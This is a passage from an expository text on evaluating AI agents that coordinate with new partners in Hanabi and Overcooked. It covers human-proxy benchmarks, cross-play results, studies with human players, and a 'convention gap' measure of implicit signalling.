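The toolkit's score is the candidate's result with a partner divided by the best response's result with that partner. It is close to coordination efficiency, except that the best possible score is an estimate. If the best response is undertrained, the ratio overstates the candidate's performance. The rule also can't select a convention that none of the possible partners learned, and their similar training may have given them all the same bias.

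*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator makes the test partners. It tested agents in a modified Overcooked with 12 unfamiliar partners, all trained with extra rewards for game events. In the Ring kitchen, a plain best-response agent scored 289 after practising with a population of ordinary self-play agents, and 336 after practising with a population trained to act more randomly. It scored 640 after practising with partners made in the same way as the test partners. Each practice population had 24 members, so population size doesn't explain the difference.

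### Programs that imitate human players

Human partners matter most for many uses of AI, but testing with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge around human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human games. They made two proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for the three-player game.

Each proxy was trained in two stages. First, a network with a memory learned to predict the next move in games from the website hanab.live. There were 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, with the colours shuffled at random. Then the network improved by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from what it had learned from people:

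loss = (1 − *w*) × L + *w* × KL(π_imitation ‖ π)

L is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's move probabilities differ from those of the imitation policy. The weight *w* was between 0.1 and 0.3.

The second stage matters because one odd move can lead a program trained only by imitation into a situation that the human records don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. The three-player imitation agents lost all their lives in about 71% of games with copies of themselves. After the second stage, this fell to 0.3%.

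Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people. In 63% of cases, the two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the move a person had made, 3 to 8 percentage points worse than before the second stage. They gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played. Agents given the same self-play training without the penalty cooperated much worse with the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

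Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies private because a researcher who downloaded them could train an agent with them directly, and its score would then show only that it had learned to play with those particular programs. Instead, researchers register an experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games on the organisers' server. Dizdarević and colleagues published only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

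### Results with the human proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues tested several standard methods. "Best response to imitation" trains an agent with an imitation policy as its partner. "Imitation with self-play" trains an agent on the public games, using the same method that produced the proxies. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Method | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
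|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to imitation | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitation with self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
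| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Human proxies* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |
| *Best response to imitation, all human games* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

The last two rows are reference points that use the private games. Off-Belief Learning has no three-player score because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player agent for it.

Two methods with high inter-seed cross-play scores, about two points apart, scored about seven points apart with the proxies. Level 4 Off-Belief Learning scored 23.76 in Hu and colleagues' inter-seed test and 21.04 with the proxies, even though it was trained without human games. Other-Play scored 21.77 between seeds but only 13.91 with the proxies.

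Other-Play's median score was 19, so at least half of its games went well. The mean is much lower because the team lost all its lives in some games. If the other games averaged 20 points, about 30% must have ended in zero. A person playing with this agent would have a good partner in most games and a disastrous one in the rest, which the mean alone doesn't show.

Some of the difference between the two methods may come from their networks. The Other-Play agent in the challenge had a feedforward network, the type that did much worse in Forkel and Foerster's cross-play tests, while the Off-Belief Learning agent that Hu and colleagues released has a recurrent one. The table also includes only one trained agent for several methods, so it can't show how much their scores vary between seeds.

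Giving DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, a description of the human players' conventions nearly doubled its average score in the two-player game but made almost no difference with three players. These scores come from only 100 games for each version and are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### One community's conventions

All the games used to train the proxies follow the H-Group conventions, a system that hanab.live players publish and teach to one another. It includes signals that a newcomer would not guess, such as the "finesse", in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play a different one. An agent trained on these games can score well by learning the system, without getting any better at cooperating with people who use a different one.

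The proxies also differ little from each other. Dizdarević and colleagues found similar scores whichever proxies they paired, and took this as evidence that the proxies had compatible strategies. If the two-player proxies score about 22.8 together, their diversity by Nekoei and colleagues' measure is only 0.09 (1 − 22.8/25). The test has almost the same weakness as inter-seed cross-play in this respect, because both proxies learned from the same games.

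Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. Players learn and mix different techniques, so the records contain a variety of styles. The proxies also remember the game so far and can respond when a partner does something unexpected. Dizdarević and colleagues also argue that human strategies are worth testing against in their own right, because agents will have human partners in the real world.

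This is a good defence if the agent will play with H-Group players. An arbitrary human convention can still be the right one to learn, just as drivers in Britain should keep to the left. The shared-convention problem arises when an evaluator treats the agent's score with these players as evidence about people in general.

The players whose games were used to train the proxies score higher than is typical even on their own website, hanab.live. Those two-player games average 23.09 points, and none scored zero. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) took 425 hanab.live games from players of all skill levels, which averaged 18.52. An older estimate for pairs on the site, cited in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), was 17.

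One comparison suggests that the main result does not depend on this community. Clone Bot learned from games on a different website, and with it, level 4 Off-Belief Learning also scored about twice as much as Other-Play. The scores were much lower with Clone Bot than with the other kind of human proxy. An evaluator could extend this check by training proxies on records from several communities and reporting a separate score for each.

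### What an imitation can lose

A proxy can also fail to learn some of the conventions in its own training games. Fukushima and Puphal trained an imitation agent on 1,700 of the challenge's public games and paired it with a level 5 Off-Belief Learning agent. The imitation agent reproduced the common human habit of playing a new card immediately after a colour hint that points to it, but not rare conventions such as the finesse.

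When people play a card that no hint has touched right after a colour hint about another card, the play fails only 5.7% of the time. The imitation agent also played untouched cards, but when the card was its newest one, the play failed 95.5% of the time. The agent had learned that people sometimes make this kind of play, but not when they make it.

As a control, Fukushima and Puphal trained a second imitation agent on the same number of games between Off-Belief Learning agents, and it kept most of their habits. They found that the first agent, which imitated humans, lost the conventions that appeared least often in the human games.

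The challenge's own proxies might have kept these conventions, since they learned from far more games and then improved by self-play. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those proxies, and the published checks can't show whether they kept the conventions. Plays that follow a hint about another card make up less than 2% of all plays in the public games, so a proxy could get all of them wrong with hardly any effect on its average accuracy or on how often it gives hints. An agent that used a finesse correctly would then lose, with the proxy, points it would have gained with a person.

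### Tests with real people

Studies with people avoid these problems, and researchers can also ask the players what they thought of their partner. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The players did not know which partner was which. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question.

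Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, to find out whether tests between AI agents could predict which AI teammates people prefer. They had a pool of Hanabi agents play with each other, then chose eight for games with 241 people. HolmesBot and RandomBot are also rule-based, and RandomBot picks legal moves at random.

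| Agent | Self-play | Same algorithm, different runs | Inter-algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play with card prediction | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play with card prediction | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
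| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| RandomBot | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

Other-Play had the highest inter-algorithm score, six points above SmartBot, although people had preferred SmartBot in the 2021 study. In the new study, self-play and cross-play scores predicted people's preferences only weakly to moderately, and the score that the person and the agent achieved together predicted them weakly. Measures of how varied an agent's actions were, and of how often it made obviously good or bad moves, predicted preferences better. Discarding a card that the agent already knows it can play, for example, is an obviously bad move.

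The evidence about inter-seed cross-play is limited because only five of the eight agents have a score for it. Three of these agents are levels of the same method, and all five scores lie between 21 and 24. A wider range of scores might have predicted preferences better.

Siu and colleagues recommend that training discourage moves that a person could see as irrational. Private conventions can produce such moves, because a useful signal to a training partner can look like a mistake to someone who doesn't know the convention.

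A person's score with an agent is also easier to judge when compared with their score with another person. The design of *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) allows this comparison, though the study's purpose was to develop questionnaires about teamwork. Each of 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent, and two with a learning agent that had trained with the rule-based one.

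The recent study that tested Overcooked agents with 12 artificial partners also tested them with 119 people from two crowdsourcing sites. Each person played in one of three kitchens, with one four-minute round for each of three agents. The agent built for the study, which was trained without human data, sorts possible partners into types and updates its estimate of the current partner's type during the game. The other two were a plain best-response agent and one trained with artificially generated partners.

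The adaptive agent earned significantly higher team scores than the other two agents. People also trusted it more than the plain best-response agent and found the teamwork more fluent. All three agents were slowed to human speed, because people take only three or four actions in the time the game allows ten. This matched the agents better to their partners, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* notes that it may also have made planning ahead harder for them.

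## Measuring the convention in the agents' play

Pairing scores measure how well agents cooperate, but not what they agree on. Two agents from different seeds that score well together might both treat a colour hint as an instruction to play the card, or they might both use only the literal content of hints. An evaluator has to examine their moves to tell which.

### Tables of responses

In two-player Hanabi, an agent has 20 possible actions: play or discard any of its five cards, or name any of the five colours or five ranks. For the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games per agent and calculated how often each action followed each of the partner's actions. The full table has 400 entries, and they published the quarter that covers plays and discards after hints, for the best agent from each training method and that agent's worst partner.

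These tables showed that the SAD agents used contradictory colour codes and that one agent played its fifth card after any colour hint. They also helped explain why the best agent trained with SAD and Other-Play was easier to play with. It tended to use colour hints either to tell its partner to keep a card or to clarify, together with a later rank hint, what a card was. Muglich and colleagues still used such tables in 2025 to interpret their Hanabi agents.

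Siu and colleagues reduced the responses to single numbers, including the mutual information between a player's action and the partner's next action, which is zero if the two are independent. But mutual information can't show whether two seeds share a code. Suppose one seed always plays after hint A and discards after hint B, while another does the reverse. If the hints are equally common, both seeds have a mutual information of one bit, yet they would misread every hint from each other. To find out whether seeds share a code, an evaluator has to compare their response tables.

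The tables also average over very different situations. Siu and colleagues point out that human conventions usually depend on several features at once, such as how long a player has held a card and whether a hint has applied to it. An agent that often plays its first card after a red hint may be following a private code, or the information it has may already show that the card is safe to play.

### What players know about the cards they play

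In the Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues instead sorted the cards that agents played into four groups: colour and rank both known, only colour known, only rank known, and neither known. Players can learn a card's colour or rank from hints or by counting the visible cards.

Level 1 agents had complete knowledge of most cards they played, a much larger share than for any other agent. The higher levels of Off-Belief Learning used a balance of colour and rank, like Clone Bot. The SAD agent often played cards it knew little about, which fits its use of private codes.

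However, the four groups don't separate conventions from safe or sensible plays. If the red and green stacks have both reached 2, a card that must be a red 3 or a green 3 is certain to succeed, but it counts as "only rank known". Level 1's occasional gambles on unknown cards fall into the same group as SAD's coded plays. A better measure would use the probability that each card succeeds.

### The convention gap

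Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate this probability exactly. For every card a player plays, they work out the chance of failure from what the rules guarantee: the colours and ranks that hints confirm or rule out, and the cards the player can see. The calculation ignores why the partner chose a particular hint. They then define

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

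and report it in percentage points. A positive gap means that the plays failed less often than their literal information predicts.

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is not a 1, and the player knows nothing about the rest of the hand. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would succeed. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of them would succeed, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players make 100 such plays and only 10 fail, the gap is 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

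Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The player uses only what it has seen in the game.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results. For example, the partner might pick one of the player's cards at random and toss a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank.

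Under these conditions, every deal that fits the player's observations is equally likely, so the predictions are correct on average. Fukushima and colleagues simulated 440,000 games with partners of this kind and found a gap of −0.01 points. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap therefore means that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content.

### Agreement with and without conventions

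Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap for the released Off-Belief Learning agents, including a fifth level that the original paper did not report. They also measured it in the 425 hanab.live games mentioned earlier, in which 155 people made 9,017 plays. They had removed games and accounts that appeared to involve bots.

| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
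|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, different seeds | 7.7% | 6.5% | 1.22 |
| Level 1, self-play | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2, self-play | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3, self-play | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4, self-play | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5, self-play | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Humans | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier based on the literal information alone, yet they fail less often than level 1 agents, so they must be getting additional information from their partners' choices.

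Cross-play between seeds barely distinguishes these levels. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, cross-play scores were only 0.07 points below self-play scores at level 1 and 0.34 points below at level 4. But level 1 seeds agree while using almost no conventions, as their gap of 1.22 shows, whereas level 4 agents rely heavily on conventions.

No published study measures the convention gap between two level 4 seeds, but Fukushima and Puphal's October 2026 study measured a similar case, pairing each of five level 4 seeds with each of five level 5 seeds. The pairs averaged 23.80 points, with a convention gap of about 19 points on each side. Agents from different training runs can therefore score well together because they have learned compatible conventions, and the score alone doesn't show whether they relied on any.

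A large gap does not imply skill, since the humans had a larger gap than the Level 5 agents but averaged only 18.52 points per game to the agents' 24.16. Fukushima and Puphal repeated the human measurement on a second set of games, the public ones from the human-proxy benchmark, and found a gap of 27.62. The two sets share no games, but both come from hanab.live and so reflect the H-Group conventions.

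### Finding the conventions

Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays into situations to find out which conventions produce the gap. The table gives each situation's share of all plays, followed by its gap in points.

| Situation | Level 1 | Level 5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played right after a colour hint on the card | 18.1% / 1.0 | 40.4% / 40.3 | 29.0% / 40.9 |
| Played right after a rank hint on the card | 36.9% / 3.7 | 24.3% / 11.9 | 24.5% / 20.1 |
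| Hint on the card came earlier | 40.6% / 1.3 | 33.7% / 6.4 | 41.1% / 16.8 |
| No hint on the card, newest card | 2.0% / −13.9 | 0.8% / 23.5 | 2.9% / 48.8 |
| No hint on the card, older card | 2.3% / −9.8 | 0.7% / 18.3 | 2.5% / 43.2 |

The first row accounts for three quarters of the level 5 gap. After a colour hint, level 5 agents play cards with a predicted failure rate of 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays fail. Roughly, the higher-level agents have learned that a colour hint means "play this card". This fits the earlier pairing results, in which level 4 agents did much better with Color Bot than with Rank Bot.

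Averaging over a broad situation can hide a strong convention, so Fukushima and Puphal also classified plays by six features, including the partner's last move, the card's hint history and the number of hint tokens left. They defined the categories on half of the games and measured the gaps on the other half, so chance patterns in the first half could not inflate the results. At level 5, the largest gap was 62.2 points, for cards that the player knew only by colour and had held for at least one turn after the hint. The table includes these plays in its third row, where the average gap is only 6.4 points.

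In common situations, humans and the higher-level agents have similar gaps. They differ mainly in how they respond to hints that point to another card. Humans make 2.64% of their plays right after a colour hint on a different card, compared with 0.28% for level 5 agents. When no hint has touched the card they play, humans have a predicted failure rate of 69.6% and an actual rate of 5.7%, a gap of 63.9 points. The level 5 gap for the same kind of play is 6.1 points.

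This human habit matches the finesse from the H-Group conventions. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that Off-Belief Learning may be unable to develop it, because each level builds on the previous level's hints, which convey information about the cards they touch.

### Blocking conventions

A large gap shows that players depart from the literal prediction, but not how many points they gain by doing so. To measure the gain, Fukushima and Puphal blocked one category of plays at a time. Whenever a level 5 agent's preferred move was in the blocked category, the agent had to take its next choice. Each condition used the same 1,000 shuffled decks.

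Blocking any frequent play disrupts the game, whether or not it involves a convention, so the control was to block plays at random at matching rates. Blocking the category that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference could be due to chance.

Fukushima and Puphal then blocked the eight categories that contributed most, first one at a time and then all together. The eight separate losses added up to 0.77 points, while the loss from blocking them together was 1.84 points. This joint loss was about 0.81 points larger than the loss from random blocking, although they had to extrapolate the random-blocking control to such a high blocking rate.

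The joint loss is larger because agents can replace one blocked play with another that uses the same information. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked only the immediate response to a colour hint, the agents often played the card on a later turn instead, and the score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Blocking every play of a card that had received only colour hints increased the loss to 5.77 points and reduced the convention gap to 3.5.

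So the agents may still need conventions even if blocking one habit has little effect. The losses also apply only to these agents, because agents that practised under the same restrictions might find better substitutes.

### Limits of the gap

A helpful partner can produce a gap even if the players have no agreement. Fukushima and colleagues paired a rule-based agent that hints playable cards with a simple program that always plays the newest card its partner has just hinted. The gap was 15.50 points, although neither had learned to play with the other. The small level 1 gap may have a similar cause, because level 1 agents also tend to hint playable cards.

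The gap also depends on both players, so an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of one agent. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 earlier games between people and three rule-based agents. With each agent, people played cards with a predicted failure rate of about 40%. When the agent chose hints by the action it wanted the person to take, 14.4% of these plays failed, a gap of 24.1 points. When the agent did not reason about intentions, 34.4% failed, a gap of 6.2 points.

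A gap near zero doesn't prove that conventions are absent, because opposite effects can cancel. When a level 1 agent moved first with a level 5 partner, the gap on its own plays was 0.12 points. But the gap was −19.5 for cards that no hint had touched, 2.5 for cards touched once and 0.3 for cards touched more often. Untouched cards were only 4% of plays, so the small positive gaps on the other plays offset their large negative gap. An agent that plays only cards certain to succeed also has a gap of zero, whatever its partner's hints mean.

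The method needs exact probabilities. Hanabi has a known deck and clear rules for success, so a program can count every possible hand. In Overcooked, it is much less obvious what a cook should expect from literal information alone. Fukushima and colleagues think the approach could work in other tasks if it used approximate predictions, but errors in those predictions could look like conventions. Even in Hanabi, the measure covers only played cards, so it can miss a private signal that tells a partner what to discard.

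### Comparing seeds in each situation

Two seeds can have equally large gaps and still use different conventions. One might signal playable cards by colour and the other by rank. Both could have an overall gap of 20 points in self-play, but they would misinterpret each other's signals in cross-play.

Comparing the gap in each situation would show this difference. Fukushima and Puphal did this for the self-play games of five seeds at each of levels 2 to 5. The gap varied little between seeds in the most frequent categories with large gaps. It varied more in rare categories, each covering less than 1% of plays. In one rare level 5 category, for example, it ranged from 31.5 to 52.4 points.

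But two seeds can have matching gaps in self-play and still use different conventions. Suppose a colour hint touches two cards, and one seed takes it to mean "play the newer card" and the other "play the older card". Both could have a gap of 40 points after colour hints. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure each situation when the seeds play together, with each seed in turn receiving the hints. If their conventions differ in a situation, more plays will fail there and the gap will shrink.

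Fukushima and Puphal observed such a drop between levels. After a colour hint from another level 5 agent, a level 5 agent's plays failed 0.8% of the time and the gap was 40.3 points. After one from a level 1 agent, which doesn't follow the same convention, 13.3% failed and the gap was 14.1 points.

For two seeds of the same algorithm, the evaluator should report the predicted and actual failure rates in each situation as well as the gap. The gap can also shrink because an agent chooses safer cards, which lowers the predicted rate without necessarily raising the actual one. If the gap stays large between seeds, the evaluator can repeat the measurement with partners whose conventions are known, such as Rank Bot and Color Bot. If the gap after colour hints then stays large with Color Bot but nearly disappears with Rank Bot because more plays fail, that would be strong evidence that the seeds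 share a colour convention.
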